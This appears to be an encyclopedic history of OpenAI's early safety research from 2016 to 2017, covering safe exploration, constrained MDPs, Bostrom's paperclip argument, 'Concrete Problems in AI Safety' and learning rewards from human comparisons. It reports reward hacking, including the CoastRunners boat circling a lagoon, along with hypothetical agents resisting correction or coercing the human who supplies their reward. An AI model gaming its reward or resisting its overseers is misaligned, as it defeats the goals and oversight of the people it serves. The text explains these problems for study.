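# OpenAI's early safety team, 2016 to 2019: where safe reinforcement learning met AI alignment

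## Safe exploration and alignment before 2016

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Between 2016 and 2019, its safety researchers studied safe exploration, which is how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing harm on the way, and alignment, which is how to make a machine pursue what people actually want. Work on alignment produced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later used to train chatbots.

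Safe exploration and alignment are both older problems than OpenAI, and before 2016 their literatures were largely separate. Engineers who worried about crashing robots wrote much of the work on safe exploration. The alignment literature grew out of arguments about machines far more capable than any that existed.

### How a machine learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying things and receiving a score. For example, a wheeled robot might have to carry parts across a factory floor to a workbench. At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and the positions of the things around it. It picks an action, such as turning left or speeding up. The world then changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and the robot receives a reward, a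 number that scores what has just happened. The engineers might give it 1 for reaching the bench and 0 for everything else.

The robot's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which grew partly out of work on OpenAI's safe exploration team, describes training as two alternating phases. In the first, the agent acts and collects experience. In the second, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The robot has to explore, because if it never happens to reach the bench, it has nothing to learn from.

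What training maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the reward of 1 at the bench counts for about 0.35 if it comes at step ten and about 0.12 at step twenty, so reaching the bench sooner gives a higher return. Because the floor is unpredictable, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. J(π) is the expected return, the average over all possible runs under π.

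A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a distribution μ over starting states, and the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest J(π).

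People crossing the floor do not figure in any of this unless the reward mentions them. An engineer could subtract points for collisions, and whether that is good enough became a point of dispute later. The alternative is to keep a second score. Achiam credits the standard form, the constrained Markov decision process, to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here C is a cost function, which might give 1 each time the robot bumps into somebody and 0 otherwise. J_C(π) is the expected total cost under policy π, calculated in the same way as J(π) but with C in place of R. The cost limit, d, is the highest expected cost that the designer will accept. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. Suppose the short route earns 0.35 with an expected cost of 0.3, and the long route earns 0.12 with an expected cost of 0.02. If d = 0.05, the short route is ruled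 out, however much faster it is. Engineers also used this form for problems unrelated to safety, such as keeping delay low in a communication network with limited power.

That inequality limits an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally have a very bad run. Some researchers therefore put the limit on the probability of a high cost, or on the average cost of the worst outcomes. The inequality also defines which policies are acceptable without providing a way to find one while avoiding unacceptable ones. Achiam says explicitly that the framework does not, by itself, produce safe behaviour during learning.

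### What safe-RL researchers had by 2015

García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) brought two decades of scattered work together under one name. It defines safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters that the system performs reasonably, respects safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers both researchers who wanted a system that was safe once trained and those with the much harder goal of making it safe while it was still learning.

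García and Fernández sort the methods by what they change. One family changes the quantity that the agent maximises. A toy problem from Matthias Heger's 1994 work illustrates this with two policies, one earning 311 on average and the other 310 (leaving out a small term common to both). The first can earn as little as 44 on a bad run, while the second never earns less than 310. An agent that maximises expected return takes the first, and an agent that maximises its worst outcome takes the second, which most people would surely prefer.

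The worst-case rule does not work well in every environment, however. Chris Gaskett tested an algorithm built on it in a simulated world with a cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Other researchers penalised the variance of the return instead, on the theory that an agent with steady returns is safe. A grid world from Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki provides a counterexample. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, it slips in a wrong direction 21% of the time, and entering an "error state" ends the run. García and Fernández found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals. The worst-case rule does not help in this grid either, because every policy has the same worst case.

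Constraints belong to this family too. By 2015 they had been used in practice at least once, when Naoki Abe and colleagues deployed a constrained RL system for tax collection at New York State's tax department, with legal, business and staffing limits built in. García and Fernández call constraints an intuitively natural answer to safe exploration, but they also list drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a badly chosen one permits too much or too little. Worse, the constrained methods they surveyed did not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

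The other family leaves the objective alone and changes how the agent explores. An agent that starts from nothing and explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. If it is flying a helicopter, it has to crash to learn that crashing is bad. To avoid this, it needs outside knowledge from demonstrations, a decent starting policy or a teacher who can step in. The winners of the helicopter task in a 2009 RL competition seeded their search with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. García and Fernández had built such a method themselves in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from mediocre but robust behaviour and adds small random variations. When the agent reaches a state unlike any it knows, the teacher's action replaces its own. They tested the method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering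 and running a simulated business.

The methods in the survey measured risk by variance, error states, unfamiliarity or a human's judgement, and García and Fernández concluded that this variety made it difficult to design a common benchmark. Most of the methods worked only on small problems with few possible states or actions. Far fewer could handle the continuous positions and movements of a real robot.

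### Staying where mistakes can be undone

One proposal in the survey included a general definition of safety. It came from Berkeley, where several of OpenAI's early researchers trained. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts with the example of a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. The novice repeatedly lifts it just off the ground and puts it down, staying low enough that cutting the engine would do no damage. Standard exploration algorithms don't take this kind of precaution. Their guarantees rest on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash.

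Moldovan and Abbeel turn the assumption into a requirement. Let s₀ be a home state, and let somebody recall the agent at an unpredictable time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

probability of getting back to s₀ after recall ≥ δ

where δ is a safety level that the user picks, say 0.98. They do not demand certainty, because in most real environments some unlucky sequence of events can always break the machine.

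The probability in that condition reflects the agent's uncertainty about the terrain. Suppose the agent considers two maps equally likely, and the way home runs through a different square on each. The agent should not go, even though a way home exists on either map, because it would not know which way to take. Forbidding dangerous states is not enough either, since the same action can be part of a safe plan and of an unsafe one.

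Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that can be checked quickly. Every policy that meets it is δ-safe, but it also rules out some safe policies. Their algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, with a cautious estimate of its chance of success. It then looks for the plan that explores most while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or above. This second step is a constrained MDP of the kind described earlier.

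Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated Mars rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could get stuck in any crater. They scored each exploration method by how much it reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's terrain map over 15,000 time steps.

| Explorer | Reduction in uncertainty |
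|---|---|
| No safety condition | 3,214 |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 |

The explorer with no safety condition quickly got stuck in a crater. With the required safety level set at δ = 0.98, the explorer learned more than twice as much, but planning took about 6 seconds per step instead of 1.6. Perfect safety (δ = 1) was not achievable on this terrain. The best map came from a safety guarantee of 70%, which few space agencies would accept.

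Caution helped the rover map more terrain because a rover that gets stuck can't continue mapping. This is surprising, since people tend to assume that safety reduces performance. If the rover had risked harming someone else instead of itself, caution would not have helped it map more.

Other researchers took up the idea in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which presents an algorithm that starts from a few states known to be safe and cautiously expands that set. The algorithm provides similar guarantees with less computation. The paper still describes safe exploration as an open problem with several competing definitions.

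Achiam grants that reversibility can be a good rule of thumb in robotics, but points out that using it as the definition of safety rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a surgical robot cannot put back an inflamed appendix it has removed, and a delivery robot is not supposed to take back a parcel it has handed over. Robotics researchers had discussed this problem by 2014.

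Requiring reversibility can also forbid too little, depending on what the state includes. If the factory robot's state is only its own position, a robot that knocks a worker down and rolls back to its starting point counts as safe. If the state also includes the worker's health, the collision becomes irreversible, as it should, but so does every other lasting change that the designer includes, even a welcome one. Someone still has to decide which changes matter. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework also accepts other conditions, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of states that the designer has marked as safe.

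### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

The alignment literature starts from a machine that has no trouble learning. Its best-known statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the worry about such machines back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Burden et al. treat Bostrom's book as the culmination of the arguments that followed.

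Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent system whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system finds that it can make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. People who try to interfere would reduce the number of paperclips, so the system has a reason to stop them. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves what its makers literally specified, but in a way they would hate.

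The obvious repair, asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, still gives the system a reason to go on counting and to turn the planet into counting equipment. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount raises the probability of success a little.

Two further claims extend the paperclip argument to machines in general. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a system will not develop kinder aims merely by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, staying switched on and keeping their goals unchanged. If both claims are true, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous even if nobody intended harm.

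The strength of these arguments was disputed and still is. They were thought experiments, and Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical. Burden et al. also question its central assumption, that an advanced system would act as a strict maximiser of some quantity. Humans are the most generally intelligent species known, and they do not obviously maximise anything. But RL agents learn by maximising expected reward, so the assumption is not far-fetched for the kind of system in the factory example.

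Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Achiam uses a narrower definition, under which an agent should behave in accordance with its user's intentions. The two definitions can conflict, since a user may intend something that is bad for everyone else, but most of the technical work concerns the narrower problem of making an AI system act as its users or designers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects on a comparable scale. A misaligned system does not necessarily pose an existential risk, but Bostrom claims that it would if it were capable enough.

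In 2015 an open letter brought the subject to working AI researchers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the accompanying agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where they "vigorously contest" the charge that their concerns were anti-AI. A later agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes theirs as a set of research areas for keeping AI robust and beneficial to society. Dewey's and Russell's affiliations suggest that the literatures on safe exploration and alignment were drawing closer. Daniel Dewey worked on machine superintelligence at Bostrom's institute. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was a professor at Berkeley, where Moldovan and Abbeel had written about helicopters and rovers.

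### Two meanings of failure

Researchers in safe exploration take the constrained MDP's reward R, cost C and limit d as given, and ask what an agent will do before it has learned to respect them. The agent fails if it exceeds the limit or enters a state from which it cannot recover, and the designer knows in advance what such a failure looks like. Bostrom's paperclip system fails even though it has finished learning, because it is very good at maximising its expected return J(π) and J(π) was the wrong objective.

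The danger therefore comes at different times. A helicopter learning to fly is most dangerous early on, when it knows least, and practice generally makes it safer. García and Fernández's definition also covers deployment, but the distinctive difficulty of exploration is the harm done while learning. If a system has the wrong goal, practice makes it more dangerous, because it uses every gain in skill to pursue that goal, and a capable enough system may also use its skill to keep its overseers from correcting it.

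García and Fernández list the agent itself, the learning system and "external entities" as possible victims, and their examples range from wrecked helicopters to bankrupt companies. These losses are serious, but people outside the experiment survive to learn from them, and engineers who lose a helicopter can build another and adjust the threshold. Bostrom's scenario harms everybody, and an existential catastrophe by definition leaves no second attempt. Researchers could hold both concerns at once, and a list of problems published in 2016 included both safe exploration and wrongly specified goals, but a person could spend a career on safe exploration without ever thinking about wrongly specified goals.

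## 2016 to early 2017: A shared list of problems and the first safety hires

In June 2016, when OpenAI was six months old, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, et al., 2016) included safe exploration and wrongly specified goals in a single list of problems. Only one of its six authors, John Schulman, gave OpenAI as his affiliation. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, which led the project. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, though he did a small part of his work on the paper at OpenAI.

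The paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Deliberately using AI to attack people is a separate problem, as are privacy and fairness, which the paper mentions but sets aside.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. In the first kind, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so the system would do harm even if it had unlimited data and learned perfectly. In the second, the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't check for it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few samples. In the third, the objective is right, but the system learns the wrong behaviour because it has too little data or data that does not match the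 world it acts in.

| Cause | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision, if its reward is for seeing no mess |
| Right objective, too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
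| Right objective, trouble in learning | Safe exploration | Try out a new mopping strategy on an electrical outlet |
| Right objective, trouble in learning | Distributional shift | Clean a factory by methods that are safe only in an office |

### The five problems in detail

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of its five problems and refers readers to García and Fernández for a full review. It mainly adds a reason to think that the usual fixes will stop working. Engineers often program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such overrides work if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them in advance, but nobody could list everything that might go wrong for an agent running a power grid. Researchers had not yet applied more principled methods, such as optimising for the worst outcome, to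 deep neural networks. The paper also calls for a broad set of simulated environments with different kinds of hidden danger, so that an agent could not succeed by memorising the hazards of one helicopter contest or one Mars simulation. OpenAI released a set of this kind, Safety Gym, in 2019.

Distributional shift also had a long literature, much of it in statistics and econometrics. The main worry is that a system will do badly in unfamiliar surroundings while remaining confident. For example, an office robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap.

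The authors had much less to build on for side effects. An engineer who is worried about a vase can subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general idea is to penalise change itself. In the crudest version, the robot loses points in proportion to

d(sₜ, s₀)

which is the distance between the present state of the room and the state it started in. Unfortunately this penalty covers everybody's changes, so the robot would gain by stopping the office staff from moving their own things. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box, since letting go is not harmless. The distance measure also has to settle whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing. Moldovan and Abbeel's reversibility condition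 had met the same difficulty over which changes to count.

Another option is to penalise the robot for having influence, so that it avoids getting into a position to do damage. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, captures how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. But it can understate the damage an agent could do. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not.

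Reward hacking often begins with a measure that works well until somebody optimises it. For example, a cleaning robot's success might track how much bleach it uses, but if the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests about ten partial defences. One is the trip wire, a deliberate loophole that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. An agent that uses the loophole sets off an alarm and is stopped. The paper concedes that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

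In the scalable oversight example, the robot's true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. No one can do that thousands of times, so the robot needs a substitute that is easier to measure, such as visible dirt, which can lead to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues propose a form of training in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of runs but has to do well on all of them. As a first experiment, they suggest a simple pole-balancing task with the reward shown on a random 10% of runs, to test whether the agent learns nearly as fast as usual. One approach is to train a second model to predict the missing rewards, as Christiano and Amodei did in 2017 using human judgements.

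### Long-term risk in the paper

*Concrete Problems* mentions superintelligence mainly to explain why the authors leave it out. They write that public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, and they cite Bostrom's book. They think accidents can be discussed productively without these scenarios, and that using them can lead to imprecise speculation. Under the heading "Futurist Community", they describe Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of very advanced AI. They note that neither had done much with modern machine learning.

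"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also addresses the long-term concern. It argues that experiments on present systems should help against a wide range of risks, "both short- and long-term". Its conclusion calls small accidents a very concrete threat and larger ones harder to gauge, and considers it prudent to develop methods that will still apply as systems become more powerful. In a passage close to Bostrom's own argument, it says that an agent whose reward is supplied by a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that human to get more of it.

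People with quite different worries could therefore endorse the same list. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and the five problems minor for now but important for future systems. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper as a guide to the research he most wanted to fund to reduce risks from advanced AI. Four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview that the risk researcher Seth Baum conducted for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had praised the paper. Amodei thought that such critics had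 mostly objected to vagueness, and he regarded Bostrom's scenarios as the same problems in a system more powerful than people.

This breadth was deliberate. In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Amodei said that picking problems with both a short-term and a long-term version was an explicit strategy. He also thought that many machine learning researchers took "AI safety" to mean a fear of malevolent machines, and he wanted to give them something they could work on without sharing that fear. The paper is therefore poor evidence of what any individual author feared.

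### The boat race

In December 2016, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Amodei, described how a real agent playing a computer game had found the same kind of loophole as the imaginary cleaning robot.

CoastRunners was one of many games that OpenAI used to train agents through Universe, its software for connecting agents to ordinary games and websites. Most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, so they used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

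The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

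The agent did very well by its reward function, which gave it no incentive to finish the race. It had explored enough to find a strategy that the designers had missed, and more training would only have made it better at circling. A cost limit on collisions, the standard tool in constrained RL, might only have produced a boat that circled the lagoon without catching fire.

Amodei told Wiblin that the lesson was how opaque the link between reward and behaviour can be. A small change to the reward can greatly change the behaviour, and a designer can wrongly think a reward function is clear. One harmless game cannot show how common this is, but the people who misread its score were specialists, and some had just helped write a paper about this kind of mistake.

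Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, who try to finish. It could learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Or people could rate its runs, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. They expected these remedies to have problems too. For example, an agent that had learned from dozens of racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty might assume the same in a setting where the consequences are much worse.

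The boat became a stock example. DeepMind (2020), for instance, used it to illustrate the danger of reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards on the way to its goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can change which policy is best.

### The first two safety researchers

Amodei joined OpenAI around July 2016, within weeks of the paper's release. He had earned a doctorate in physics from Princeton, where he applied models from statistical physics to the brain, then worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before moving to Google. OpenAI introduced him to its readers as a lead author on both the safety paper and Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser.

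By his own account, speech recognition made him think about safety. In Conn's transcript, he told Baum about systems that performed very well on unaccented American speakers in a quiet room and terribly on anyone else. He also mentioned Google photo software that had labelled black people as gorillas. Reinforcement learning worried him more because RL systems were beginning to control physical things such as robots and cars. He had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, and found them thought-provoking, but he believed that machine learning researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system people could build.

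Christiano came to OpenAI from AI safety and learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can learn from data. In *Team update*, Brockman introduced him in 2016 as a Berkeley doctoral student who had "written extensively" about AI safety and had won awards at a leading theory conference for work on optimisation and online learning. The podcast host Daniel Filan dates his doctorate in learning theory to 2017. Christiano started as an intern, and OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017, when the company had 45 people, lists him among the interns who had joined full-time. He stayed until 2021 and led alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

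So neither of them had trained in safe exploration. Others at OpenAI did have that background. Pieter Abbeel, who had written about the Mars rover with Moldovan, took leave from Berkeley to work at OpenAI full-time, and the engineer Jie Tang had worked on autonomous helicopters in Abbeel's laboratory. But OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon* describes Abbeel's task as combining RL with unsupervised learning, which is learning from data without labels or rewards. This research aimed to make agents more capable. The January 2017 recruits were not safety specialists either. Tom Brown, who soon worked with Christiano and Amodei on human comparisons, had run the technical side of a start-up that arranged for strangers to meet. Alex Ray, later a member of the Safe Exploration team, had built radio encryption for small satellites.

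When Wiblin visited in mid-2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and Amodei described the safety team as "myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei's speaker biography for Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* still lists safe exploration among his team's topics, along with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and bringing humans into the training of RL agents.

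### Open Philanthropy's grant

OpenAI originally asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a bigger proposal. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. The money was general support, so it was not tied to safety work. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

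Open Philanthropy said the grant was more about the partnership than the money. It wanted to reduce the risk of advanced AI causing a global catastrophe, and it hoped to influence how a leading laboratory handled such risks. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do.

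When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between the two organisations.

The parties were also unusually close. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, were the two organisations that best fitted its aims, so its praise of OpenAI is less independent than it looks. The grant is better evidence about motives. By early 2017 one of OpenAI's main donors was paying for influence over catastrophic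 risk, and both of OpenAI's safety researchers were advising that donor.

### How Amodei described the work in 2017

Amodei preferred to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, because he thought nobody knew whether machines would far exceed the human level. He told Wiblin he saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AGI could not destroy humanity if its makers had handled safety badly enough. He called this a "tail risk" that people should take seriously. He did not accept the view, which he attributed to people at MIRI, that catastrophe was the default or that only extremely hard mathematics could prevent it. He said there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

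Amodei wanted to prepare for AGI by working on problems that present systems already had and more powerful ones would share. The photo software failed because its training data did not match the people who used it. An AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the real world would face the same kind of mismatch, with much more at stake. Researchers could study the problem in present systems, measure whether a method helped, and update it as systems became more powerful. Amodei admitted that some dangers were probably unique to very powerful systems and that this approach would miss them. But he doubted that anyone could identify those dangers yet, and he was suspicious of any research without an empirical feedback loop, because "it's really easy for people to fool themselves". A year earlier, according to Conn's transcript, he had told Baum much the same, calling his difference with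 the long-term risk community "more tactical".

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer looking into AI risk that summer, recorded a more specific worry in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei feared that AGI might arrive while people were still beginners at specifying complicated goals. An intelligent system has to predict, act and pursue complex goals, but researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because in a game like Go the goal is easy to state. Amodei wanted work on goals to catch up, and to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even for someone who never thought about the long term.

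This shaped who he wanted to hire. Recruits needed a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety that went beyond wanting self-driving cars not to crash. They did not have to share his expectations about AGI. He said that plenty of people had the interest but machine learning talent was scarce.

Most of Amodei's colleagues thought safety was at least worth considering, he told Wiblin, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. When he and Christiano finished their first joint project at OpenAI, on learning from human preferences, some colleagues finally saw what safety research could look like, while others thought it was ordinary machine learning and asked what it had to do with AGI. Amodei planned to write another paper and explain the connection again. If there turned out to be no connection, he said, he would be fairly happy to have done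 some good machine learning.

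## 2017: Learning a goal from human comparisons

Amodei and Christiano's first joint project at OpenAI was a collaboration with DeepMind, released in June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents by trial and error without giving them a reward function. Instead, people watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and chose the one they preferred. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the reward the model predicted.

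The method is meant for tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify, such as a robot scrambling an egg. A hand-written formula based on the robot's sensor readings might well reward behavior nobody wants, as the game score did in the boat race. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they raise this concern.

People can also show a machine what they want by doing the task themselves, and the agent can then copy them or infer a reward from their behaviour. But nobody can easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person could instead score everything the agent does, but that would take far too long, because deep RL agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

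Other researchers had already trained agents from comparisons, but on much smaller problems. Riad Akrour and colleagues, whose basic approach the 2017 paper follows, had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and with features chosen by hand. The 2017 paper's main contribution was making this work with deep neural networks, on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on video games that the agent saw only as images.

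### The training loop

Two kinds of network learn at the same time. The policy π picks the agent's actions. The reward model, written r̂, takes what the agent observes and does at one moment and returns a number. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts π to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who compares them.
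3. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts r̂ to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The person can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The software discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors did most of this work. They had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

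Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They used clips rather than single frames because frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. A person needs a moment to understand even a very short clip, so a slightly longer one gives more information for little extra time.

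The software also has to choose which clips to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs to get r̂. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement suggests the models have not yet learned what people think of that kind of behaviour. But disagreement is a crude guide, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

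People compare behavior most often at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behavior from a random, untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then falls but stays above zero, because an improving agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged.

### From choices to rewards

Let R₁ be the predicted reward added up over every moment of the first clip, and R₂ the same for the second. The reward model's prediction is

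P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the clips have predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the first has a 0.73 chance of being preferred. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

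The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicted a choice:

loss = −μ₁ ln P(first preferred) − μ₂ ln P(second preferred)

If the person picks the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they pick the second, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are ½. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons. An unexpected choice changes the network more than an expected one, with a slope of 0.73 instead of 0.27 in the example.

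People sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would add about 10 to the loss, and training would distort the reward model to fit it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05, so no single comparison can add more than about 3 to the loss.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

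To measure how well this worked, Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. They blanked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped ending a run when a robot fell over, because an agent could have learned from the ending alone that falling was bad. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

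The agents were trained on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a hopping robot move to the right. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight, though their progress was less steady. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model made learning easier by assigning reward to behaviour that usually leads to success. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except on a task in which a robot called Ant had to walk. Human answers were clearly better there because people had been told to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright.

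Atari games were harder, even though people made 5,500 comparisons instead of 700.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated answers matched it or came close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Simulated answers came close eventually, but learning was slower. With human answers, the Qbert agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated answers led to substantial improvement but never matched it |
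| Enduro | Human answers did better than the true score |

In most of the games, human answers worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated ones. The agent failed at Qbert, possibly because very short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by exploring at random. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from.

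In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the extremes more strongly than the paper did, writing that the method reached superhuman results in Enduro and "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. According to the paper, the Breakout agent scored 20 with simulated answers, or 50 with enough labels, and the Enduro result was comparable to that of DQN, a standard RL algorithm, trained on the true score. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

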